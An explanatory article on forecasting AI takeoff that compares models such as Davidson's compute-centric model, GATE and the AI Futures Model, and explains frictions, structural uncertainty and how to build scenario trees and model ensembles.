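# Scenario trees and multi-model ensembles for forecasting AI takeoff

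## Takeoff models, frictions and structural uncertainty

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human ability. Because nobody has observed one, researchers use quantitative models to estimate how long a takeoff would last and whether one would happen at all. These models combine equations for how fast AI improves with values for quantities such as the growth of research staff or the difficulty of finding new ideas. The models differ in both their equations and their values, and all of them omit things that could slow AI down.

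Two techniques from other forecasting fields can help forecasters cope with structural uncertainty. A scenario tree lays out the conditions under which a takeoff might occur, with a probability on each branch and a forecast at the end of each path. A multi-model ensemble is a set of structurally different models that forecast the same quantity, so that a forecaster can compare or average their results.

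### The feedback loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the basic idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a successor better than itself, and the successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

A partial version of this loop already runs inside AI companies. Better AI acts as a larger and faster research workforce, which produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI accounted for a few percent of approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with at most high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in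 August. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

The simplest way to write the loop down is a differential equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability or efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r governs how strongly the speed depends on the level already reached. If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and every doubling takes the same time. Otherwise each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the arithmetic comes out like this:

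| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold rise) | All doublings, without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20.2 years | never completed |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years | never completed |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first, so A goes to infinity on a calculable date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen, since some limit that the equation omits would prevent it. The early part of the curve, which matters most to a forecaster, could still be accurate.

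Two opposing forces determine r. In economist Charles Jones's 1995 equation for research, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, labour becomes the available computing power multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI uses it. If computing power stays fixed, the exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

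The literature uses r both for the exponent and for the "returns to research effort", which is λ/β in the symbols above. Chan and colleagues use the second meaning and cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI. For both quantities, 1 is the threshold between slowing and accelerating growth, but away from 1 their values differ. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give returns of 1.2 but an exponent of 1.1.

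The exponent also depends on what A measures. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating and roughly exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress gives r = 0 on the first measure and r = 1 on the second.

### Frictions and accelerators

A friction is anything a model omits that would slow takeoff, so what counts as a friction depends on the model. The growing difficulty of finding ideas, for example, is no longer a friction once an equation includes it as the parameter β. A frictionless model is a takeoff model run without a given set of frictions, and the label means little unless the forecaster names them.

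Research compute, the computing power companies use to test new ideas, is probably the most disputed friction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments accounted for 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A million automated researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

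Data is another constraint. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but in a field like biology, checking may require a slow and costly experiment. Time is also a constraint, because a single training run can take three months or more, however capable the system that designed it.

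Other frictions arise outside the laboratory, because more computing power requires chips, energy and the money to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that productivity will not grow fast enough to support continued investment. Slow adoption would reduce the revenue that pays for new chips, and regulation or local politics could stop data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

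Models also omit accelerators. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of explosion, of which the software loop is the classic case. A model confined to software leaves out AI that designs better chips or automates the factories that make them. It also leaves out the economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which more capable AI raises output and the extra output buys more computing power. Critics have faulted GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation and economic growth, for omitting both frictions and accelerators. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) acknowledges that GATE does not explicitly model the diffusion of technology or the robots that manual work requires, and that it includes neither a software explosion nor growth in general productivity.

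If the branches of a scenario tree run only from frictionless to severely constrained, every branch, and therefore the weighted result, is at least as slow as the frictionless run. That may be right, but it follows from the choice of branches, regardless of the probabilities assigned to them.

### Uncertain numbers and uncertain equations

Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the right numbers to put into a given set of equations. For example, a forecaster might accept dA/dt = kA^r but not know whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. Structural uncertainty is not knowing which equations, variables or feedback loops are right.

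Modellers usually handle parameter uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a range, draw a value from each range at random, run the equations, and repeat this many thousands of times. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used 200,000 draws of six inputs. In the paper's model, acceleration can sustain itself only if both the share of research tasks that AI can perform and the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks grow fast enough. The task-share condition held in 85% of draws, the efficiency condition in 56%, and both in 49%.

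Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure "is not the probability of an SIE" (a software-driven intelligence explosion). It is the share of the model's draws that produce one when inputs are sampled from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli also cautions that the model includes only the computing power that runs automated researchers. The equations leave out computing power for experiments, so all 200,000 draws omit what might be the most important friction, and more draws would not add it. Tadepalli finds that learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, but that percentage covers only uncertainty from the six inputs, not uncertainty about the equations.

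A simulation captures even parameter uncertainty only within the ranges the modeller chooses. In an online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), one of the two conceded that the uncertainty about how far software can ultimately improve was far greater than the range in their Monte Carlo simulation. A modeller can easily widen a range that is too narrow, but this doesn't account for variables missing from the model.

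The choice of equation can determine whether modelled growth reaches infinity in finite time. Ord replaces the power law with dA/dt = A log(A). Starting from A = 2, the second doubling takes 58% as long as the first, the third 42% and the tenth 14%. The doublings initially shorten faster than in the r = 1.2 case, where the second takes 87% as long as the first. But A never reaches infinity, because the doublings do not shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. No value of r reproduces this behaviour, because under the power law, growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity in finite time. The only boundary case is r = 1 exactly, and a continuous distribution over r gives it zero probability. A Monte Carlo over r therefore implicitly rules out Ord's curve.

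Cunningham and colleagues give two equations for AI capability. The conventional one is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. An extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. If T stays at 100 while A rises from 50 to 100 and then to 1,000, capability goes from 5,000 to 10,000 to 100,000 under the conventional equation, and from 5,000 to 10,000 with no further gain under the alternative. The equations agree until A reaches 100, so observations from before that point could not be used to distinguish them. They diverge just where a software-driven takeoff would begin. Cunningham and colleagues regard the conventional equation as misspecified, since past algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large-scale training.

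A modeller can sometimes convert structural uncertainty into parameter uncertainty by writing a more general equation. For instance, dA/dt = kA^r(log A)^s contains the power law at s = 0 and Ord's curve at r = s = 1. This is worth doing where possible, but it works only for alternatives that somebody has thought of, and someone still has to decide how probable each value of s is.

### Weighting, averaging and adjusting

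Forecasters respond to these problems with three operations that are easy to confuse, because each turns a model's output into a different number.

A forecaster can weight scenarios inside one model by running the same equations under different conditions and taking a weighted average of the results, with weights that sum to one. Potlogea and Ho report two such runs of GATE. In the default run, the world invests 24% of its total output in AI in 2025. The figure falls to around 15% in the second run, which adds two optional frictions: uncertainty among investors and developers' inability to capture all the value of their research. Giving the default run a weight of 0.25 and the constrained run 0.75 produces a forecast of 17.25%. Any other weights would also produce a figure between 15% and 24%, but actual investment was far below both. The two runs share a structure, and changing their weights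 cannot correct an error they have in common.

Averaging forecasts from models with different equations can account for some structural uncertainty, but only if the models forecast the same thing, which is less common than one might expect. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's feedback loops are not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which would require each added point of capability on an index of benchmark results to raise research productivity by about 15%. A rough calculation puts the recent figure at 9%. Tadepalli's 49% concerns whether growth eventually keeps accelerating as AI improves without limit. Both results could be right, but they answer different questions, so their average would not be a meaningful forecast.

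A forecaster can adjust a model's output by judgement, without using scenarios or a second model. Suppose a model gives a median takeoff of three years, and its user reports five because the model omits data shortages and probably contains mistakes. The adjustment may well improve the forecast, but it is hard to audit because nobody else can see how much of the extra two years accounts for data shortages and how much reflects general distrust of the model. It can also count a friction twice if the user has already given weight to a scenario in which data is scarce.

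When there are results to check models against, statisticians have a standard way of weighting the models based on likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data actually observed. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one gives a 60% probability that the pace of AI progress will double this year while the other gives 20%. If the pace does double, the likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.2, and the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. Bayesian model averaging applies this rule to a set of models.

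For takeoff, the rule has almost no inputs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibrating its methods. Data from the early stages of automation are of limited help. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

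A forecaster who combines takeoff scenarios or models has to decide how to weight them if observed takeoffs cannot supply the weights, and whether averaging across models still means anything when no likelihood can score them. The forecaster also has to decide whether the spread of the combined forecast measures uncertainty about takeoff itself or only the variety of models and scenarios that people happen to have built.

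## How existing takeoff models differ in structure

Forecasters who want to average across takeoff models have few to choose from. Four produce numbers: Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, Epoch AI's GATE, a software-only model by Davidson and Tom Houlden, and the AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. All four contain some version of Jones's research equation, in which more researchers speed up progress and past discoveries make new ones harder to find. The models differ in which work AI takes over, what eventually slows progress, and what quantity they output.

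### Automating tasks one by one

Davidson's 2023 model measures AI progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Davidson estimated how much effective compute an AI would need to perform every cognitive task that people do, using the human brain as an anchor, and how much less it would need to perform 20% of them. Takeoff in this model is the time between those two points. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the tasks involved in designing chips and algorithms, which speeds up research and makes effective compute rise even faster.

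The main brake is the work that AI can't do yet. Models of this kind usually combine tasks with a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) formula:

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, each x is the amount of work done on one task, and each a is that task's weight. The exponent ρ sets how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. When ρ is below zero, it makes up for it poorly. In the extreme case, where tasks cannot replace each other at all, automating 80% of the work speeds up the whole by at most a factor of five, because people still have to do the other 20%.

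With Davidson's original settings, going from 20% to 100% took about three years, and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) arrived in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. With updated inputs, the same equations now give a median arrival date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

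GATE (2025) applies the same approach to the whole economy. Effective compute again determines which tasks AI can perform, and a CES formula combines those tasks into world output. The model divides each year's output between consumption and investment, including investment in chips and research, to make people as well off as possible over time. More output pays for more chips, which automate more tasks. Unautomated tasks and diminishing returns to research spending slow this process, as do GATE's optional frictions. With median parameters, GATE reaches AGI in 2034, though its main output is a path for economic growth. Users can run either model past the point where AI does all the research, but the developers do not claim that either describes that period well.

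### A feedback loop in software alone

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* begins roughly where the compute-centric model's takeoff ends. Davidson and Houlden start the clock when a company deploys AI that fully automates its research. They define this as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on they hold computing power constant, so that only software improves:

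dS/dt = aR^λ S^(1−β), where R = L^α C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, L is cognitive labour, C is computing power for experiments, R is the research input that labour and compute jointly produce, and a is a constant. The exponents λ and β play the same roles as in Jones's equation. Because AI does all the work, L rises in proportion to S, so better software increases the labour available to improve software further.

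Each doubling of software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p = λα and r = λα/β is the returns to research effort. At the median values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each of the first few doublings is only about 3% shorter than the last. Davidson and Houlden let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6. With p still at 0.3, each doubling initially takes 37% longer than the last at the low end of that range and 14% less time at the high end.

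The median of 1.2 depends mostly on a series of adjustments and rather little on the measurement they start from. That measurement is Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double that figure because more efficient training also yields more capable AI. They raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after training, then lower it to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows. They lower it again to 1.7 to correct for the fixed scale of hardware, and finally to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen before the explosion begins.

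A ceiling on software stops the acceleration. Davidson and Houlden place it 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. Each doubling of software lowers r by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress then slows. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for 58% of the way. Davidson and Houlden concede that this steady decline "could easily be very wrong in either direction".

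The model's output is the number of years of recent AI progress that fit into one year. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from growing compute, so with compute fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. The simulation gives a 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one year and an 18% chance of at least ten, which they round to 60% and 20%.

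The assumed initial speed-up could produce almost the same two numbers without the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden assume that deploying the AI immediately multiplies the pace of software progress by between 2 and 32, with a median of 8 and equal probability for each doubling within the range. If the pace then stayed constant, three years of progress in one year would require a multiplier of at least 6, which has a probability of 60%, and ten years would require at least 20, which has a probability of 17%. Over a full year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out. The loop's effect is visible over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 12% chance of ten years of progress within four months, which at a constant pace would require a multiplier of 60, far outside the assumed range.

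### Coding and research taste

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It splits AI research into coding, which determines how quickly a company can carry out experiments, and research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The model has three stages:

- Stage 1 ends with an Automated Coder, AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff.
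- Stage 2 ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher and which makes human researchers obsolete.
- Stage 3 runs on towards the limits of intelligence. Its main milestone is artificial superintelligence, AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The same equations apply throughout. Software efficiency, S, follows dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X, up to a constant, where T is research taste and X is the rate of completed experiments. A CES (constant elasticity of substitution) formula combines coding labour and computing power for experiments to give X.

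Davidson and Houlden's R does the same job as X, but their formula is the special case of CES in which ρ equals zero. The AI Futures Model's median setting is −0.155. That looks like a small difference. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that labour and compute have equal weight and compute stays fixed:

| Labour multiplied by | Research input at ρ = 0 | Research input at ρ = −0.155 |
|---|---|---|
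| 900 | 30 times | 13 times |
| 1 million | 1,000 times | 43 times |
| any amount, without limit | no limit | at most 88 times |

With ρ at zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is even slightly below zero, there is a limit to how much labour can compensate. Davidson and Houlden hold ρ fixed in their simulation, so it is a structural assumption in their model but an uncertain parameter in the other.

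Because compute limits what extra coding can achieve, the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model depend on research taste. Suppose AI does all the research, while coding and compute stop improving. If each doubling of effective compute doubles research taste m times, then software S improves at a rate dS/dt proportional to S^(1−β+m), and its percentage growth rate rises if m > β. The AI Futures Project calls this condition a "taste-only singularity". Ignoring the limits of intelligence, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. At the median values, β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, so there is no singularity. The condition holds in 38% of simulations. In 17%, each doubling takes less than 70% as long as the one before, which is at least as aggressive as the AI 2027 model.

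Takeoff here means the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, takeoff lasts less than one year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. These are raw outputs, before the developers adjust them by judgement. Some simulations reach superintelligence within three years without a taste-only singularity, mainly because computing power keeps growing in this model.

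The predicted start date of takeoff is more sensitive to a model's assumptions than the predicted length of takeoff is. The original version extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a single parameter, which sets whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

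In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives to the time horizon, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue the leading AI company earns. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each assigned weights to the three methods, which makes the front end of the model a small ensemble. The methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that a subconscious wish to confirm existing views may have influenced those choices. The update also changed the takeoff part of the model. Lifland raised the median estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, which speeds up takeoff. The model also began to simulate the training run of the leading AI system, because a company has to train a new system before it benefits from better software, and this slowed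 takeoff somewhat.

The model then did badly when checked against new data. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May pushed the forecast later, because it implied slower growth between the two dates.

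This kind of filtering leaves the equations unchanged, so it cannot correct an error in them. Lifland and colleagues considered both parameter changes and modelling changes as explanations for the miss, but reached no firm conclusion.

### How the form of the equation decides the result

In all the models above, the rate of progress depends on a power of the level already reached. Ord replaces that power with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A), and works out which functions produce a singularity, meaning that A goes to infinity at a finite date.

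The test is an integral. At level A, gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If f stays positive and the integral is finite, A reaches a singularity at time t*. If the integral is infinite, A may grow extremely fast but is finite at every date. For the power law f(A) = A^r, the integral equals A₀^(1−r)/(r − 1), which is finite for every r above 1. For f(A) = A log A, the time needed to reach a level A is log(log A / log A₀), which grows without limit as A increases. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), so A squares itself every 0.69 units of time.

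The two equations compare as follows if A starts at 2 and the constant k is 1 in both:

| Level reached | Time under dA/dt = A^1.2 | Time under dA/dt = A log A |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| One million | 4.04 | 2.99 |
| One trillion | 4.33 | 3.69 |
| Infinity | 4.35 | never |

The curve without a singularity reaches a trillion first. Ranking the two curves by whether growth "explodes" gives the opposite order from ranking them by the time to a millionfold gain.

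Ord offers a mechanism for A log A, which may otherwise seem contrived. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with log A because they learn a little from one another's work, then their combined output is proportional to A log A. Ord grants that the range of such functions is narrow. A(log A)^1.01 already has a singularity, and a modest amount of duplicated effort could make growth too slow to stay in the range.

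The range becomes much wider once a model includes the time it takes to go around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time. A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system can't help design its successor until it exists. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at the rate f(A) = A². In continuous time, A reaches infinity at time 1. If each trip around the loop instead takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end, A is only 2 at time 1, then goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows very fast but is finite after any number of steps. With a fixed generation time, no function f can produce a singularity.

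A singularity requires infinitely many trips around the loop to fit into a finite period, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the sum of all the trips to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. A must also grow without bound, and the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for a singularity. The speed of the loop matters far more than how much each trip achieves. If the nth trip takes 1/n units of time, the sum is infinite, and there is no singularity even if every trip multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01, the sum is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

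Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software scaffold around itself, but these cover only a small part of what makes AI better and would probably run out of improvements. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. If generation times have a floor, Ord finds it plausible that growth would go through four phases: exponential growth at human speed, faster-than-exponential growth as AI shortens the loop, a much faster exponential once the loop is as short as it can get, and a leveling off as capability nears its own limit.

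So a modeller who applies the power law in fixed-length steps instead of continuous time rules out a singularity before estimating k or r. Even in models that limit software or intelligence, the form of the equation determines how long the doublings keep getting shorter before the limit takes effect.

A model can include training time without including Ord's floor. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which the length of a training run must halve each time the pace of software progress doubles, and the company gives up some of its software gains to shorten the runs. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year was 57%, against 56% in a matching model run without retraining, and the chance of ten years was 19%, against 17%. Training runs in this variant have no minimum length, so they can keep shrinking for as long as software accelerates. Ord doubts that this can happen,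 so the result is weak evidence that training time does not matter.

### Models without a common target

| Model | What AI automates | Central equation | What stops the acceleration | Output and headline result | Equations and data shared with other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric model (2023) | Tasks in software and hardware research and the wider economy | Jones's equation, with CES across tasks | Tasks AI can't yet do | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks: about 3 years. AGI in 2040, or around 2030 with updated inputs | Jones's equation; CES; compute requirement based on the brain |
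| GATE (2025) | Tasks across the economy | CES across tasks, with Jones's equation for software | Unautomated tasks; diminishing returns to research | Path of world output. AGI in 2034 | Jones's equation; CES; compute requirement based on the brain |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | All AI research from the start | dS/dt = aR^λ S^(1−β) | Ceiling on software | Years of progress in one year: 57% for at least 3, 18% for at least 10 | Jones's equation; Epoch AI's efficiency data; AI 2027's estimates of research speed-ups |
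| AI Futures Model (2025) | Coding, then research taste | dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X | Scarce experiment compute; harder ideas; limits of intelligence | Automated Coder to superintelligence: 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years | Jones's equation; CES; METR's time horizons |
| Ord (2026) | The whole improvement loop | dA/dt = f(A), and a version in steps | Minimum generation time; ceiling on capability | Whether growth has a singularity. No probabilities | Includes the power law as a special case |

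The last column shows that these models are not fully independent, which affects how to interpret the spread of their results. Davidson worked on two of them. Davidson and Houlden also based their range for the initial speed-up partly on AI 2027's interviews with researchers and its analysis of specific sources of speed-up, so that input depends partly on work by the group that built the AI Futures Model.

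No two rows in the results column forecast the same thing. The compute-centric model's three years measures a period that ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks, while the AI Futures Model's 43% chance of less than three years refers to a period that begins when AI can do a company's coding and ends at superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden's period starts at about the point where the compute-centric model's ends, so it would make more sense to add those two models' durations than to average them.

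GATE's output is further removed, because economic growth depends on how quickly the rest of the economy puts AI to use. Software could improve a thousandfold within one company before it had much effect on GDP. Even a model of AI research may not provide a takeoff forecast. METR notes that its simpler model does not separate research taste from software engineering, and therefore regards it as a model of when automation arrives, not of the subsequent progress to superintelligence.

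### Translating one model into another's terms

Some forecasters have tried to bridge the gap. Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson and Houlden's model, estimates that it gives a roughly 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* dates milestones, with a median of November 2027 for a superintelligent AI researcher and April 2028 for superintelligence in every cognitive domain. To compare the two, Forethought had to turn milestones into years of progress:

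1. It treats AI 2027's "superhuman coder" as equivalent to Davidson and Houlden's fully automated research. AI 2027's median time from there to the superintelligent AI researcher is eight months.
2. By definition, the superintelligent researcher's lead over the top human researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median researcher at an AI company. That median researcher ranks about 1,000th in the world, so the top researcher's lead is a factor of 1,000 in rank, and doubling the lead makes it a factor of a million.
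3. The top researcher is perhaps another factor of 100 above the AI at the starting point, which only matches the average employee. The full distance is therefore a factor of 100 million.
4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that 100 millionfold in rank corresponds to a millionfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is six years of progress, which AI 2027 fits into eight months.
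5. AI 2027's median then allows five more months to reach full superintelligence. If that step is worth another four years of progress, the total is ten years in 13 months.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives an 18% chance that ten years of AI progress will happen within 12 months. Forethought therefore puts the probability at about 20%, but calls this estimate very rough and tentative.

The least supported number is the four years of progress in the final step, for which Forethought gives no derivation. AI 2027 estimates that the same step would take human researchers alone 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 to a million years. Those are years of software research by today's workforce, so they are not directly comparable with years of overall progress, but such a wide interval lends little support to any particular number. If the step were worth ten years of progress, AI 2027's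 median would amount to 16 years of progress in 13 months. Sixteen years is the greatest distance to the software ceiling that Davidson and Houlden allow, so the 20% would shrink to almost nothing.

The AI Futures Project has compared its newer model, the AI Futures Model, with the same AI 2027 median and found a 38% chance of getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence at least that fast (the share of taste-only singularities is also 38%, by coincidence). This estimate and Forethought's 20% are about the closest the two models come to forecasting the same event. But the AI Futures Model lets computing power grow during takeoff, while Davidson and Houlden hold it fixed, so some of the 18-point gap may come from the extra chips rather than from how fast AI can improve its own software.

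## Building a friction scenario tree

Each split in a friction scenario tree separates the case where a friction binds, meaning that it slows takeoff, from the case where it does not. Seismologists use the same structure, called a logic tree, to estimate how strongly the ground may shake at a site. OpenQuake's *Logic Trees*, part of the manual for a program that calculates earthquake hazard, defines a branch as a model or parameter value with its weight, and the weights of alternative branches sum to one.

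### From a question to a number

The forecaster first chooses an outcome that is defined at every endpoint of the tree, such as whether superintelligence arrives within three years of the AI Futures Model's Automated Coder milestone. The forecaster can calculate the probability of this outcome even though some frictions could stop takeoff altogether. The average length of takeoff is a poor choice because a single path on which takeoff never finishes makes the average infinite.

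The next step is to choose frictions that the model omits, since adding one already in its equations would count it twice. Each yes-or-no friction doubles the number of endpoints in the tree, so three frictions give eight and ten give 1,024. Running the model with and without each friction, alone and in combination, shows which ones hardly change the result and can be dropped. Drawing on their work on GATE, Potlogea and Ho warn that the more bottlenecks modellers add to moderate a model's results, the more they may be forcing it to give the answer they wanted. The example here keeps two frictions, slow adoption and scarce computing power.

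Each branch then needs a condition that people can check. "The leading AI company's revenue fails to double in the year after the Automated Coder arrives" is much harder to dispute than "adoption is slow". For the other friction, the matching condition is that the company's computing power fails to double in the same year, which outsiders can at least estimate. Conditions should describe causes of the outcome, not the outcome itself. If a branch is defined as "AI progress slows", forecasters already have to predict the outcome to give the branch a probability, so running the model on that branch adds little.

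The forecaster now assigns probabilities, each conditional on the branches before it (how to choose them is a problem of its own). Suppose revenue doubles with probability 0.6. If it does, computing power doubles with probability 0.75. If it doesn't, the company can afford fewer chips, and the probability is only 0.3. Multiplying along each path gives the weight of its end. Finally, the forecaster runs the model under each end's conditions, multiplies each result by its weight and adds up. With invented results, the tree looks like this:

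| Revenue doubles | Computing power doubles | Weight | Chance of superintelligence within three years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 60% | 27.0% |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 35% | 5.3% |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 50% | 6.0% |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 20% | 5.6% |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **44%** |

The frictionless run gives 60% and the whole tree gives 44%. If each end has a full distribution, the forecaster can repeat the sum for one year, two years and so on to get a combined distribution. The median of that distribution is generally not the weighted average of the medians at the ends.

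### When weights can act as probabilities

The sum is a valid probability only if the branches at each split are mutually exclusive and cover every case. Seismologists generally agree on both requirements, according to OpenQuake, although they have argued since 2005 about how to interpret the weights.

Overlapping branches count some futures twice. In the example above, a forecaster might simplify the tree to three scenarios: scarce computing power (0.43), slow revenue growth (0.40) and neither (0.45). These add up to 1.28 because futures with both frictions appear in two scenarios. Dividing each weight by 1.28 makes them sum to one, but it also cuts the scenario with neither friction from 0.45 to 0.35 only because of the double counting.

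Gaps are harder to notice, because the weights can sum to one even when the branches don't cover every case. If a tree omits a future with a 10% chance of happening, spreading that 10% over the other branches amounts to assuming that the missing future would look like their average, which is unlikely for a future that somebody forgot to include.

Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real logic trees can meet either requirement. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the rules of probability are an obstacle only if one takes each branch to mean that a model is "true". The dispute is mostly about branches that represent rival models. A condition in the world, such as computing power doubling within a year, either holds or doesn't, so a forecaster can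 meet both requirements by wording such branches carefully.

### The UK government's five futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five scenarios for testing their plans, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". Each has a score from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and global cooperation. The office says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. It declines to estimate how likely each one is.

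That is reasonable for stress-testing a policy, but putting weights on the five scenarios would break both requirements. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, and AI progress slows after 2028 in both. In Slow Burn, the causes are a shortage of computing power, the limits of current AI designs and a lack of specialised data. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. All of these causes could occur together.

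The set also leaves out some coherent combinations by design. For the original 2023 version, the office combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. The other eight have no scenario. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, and their extremes alone would give 64 combinations.

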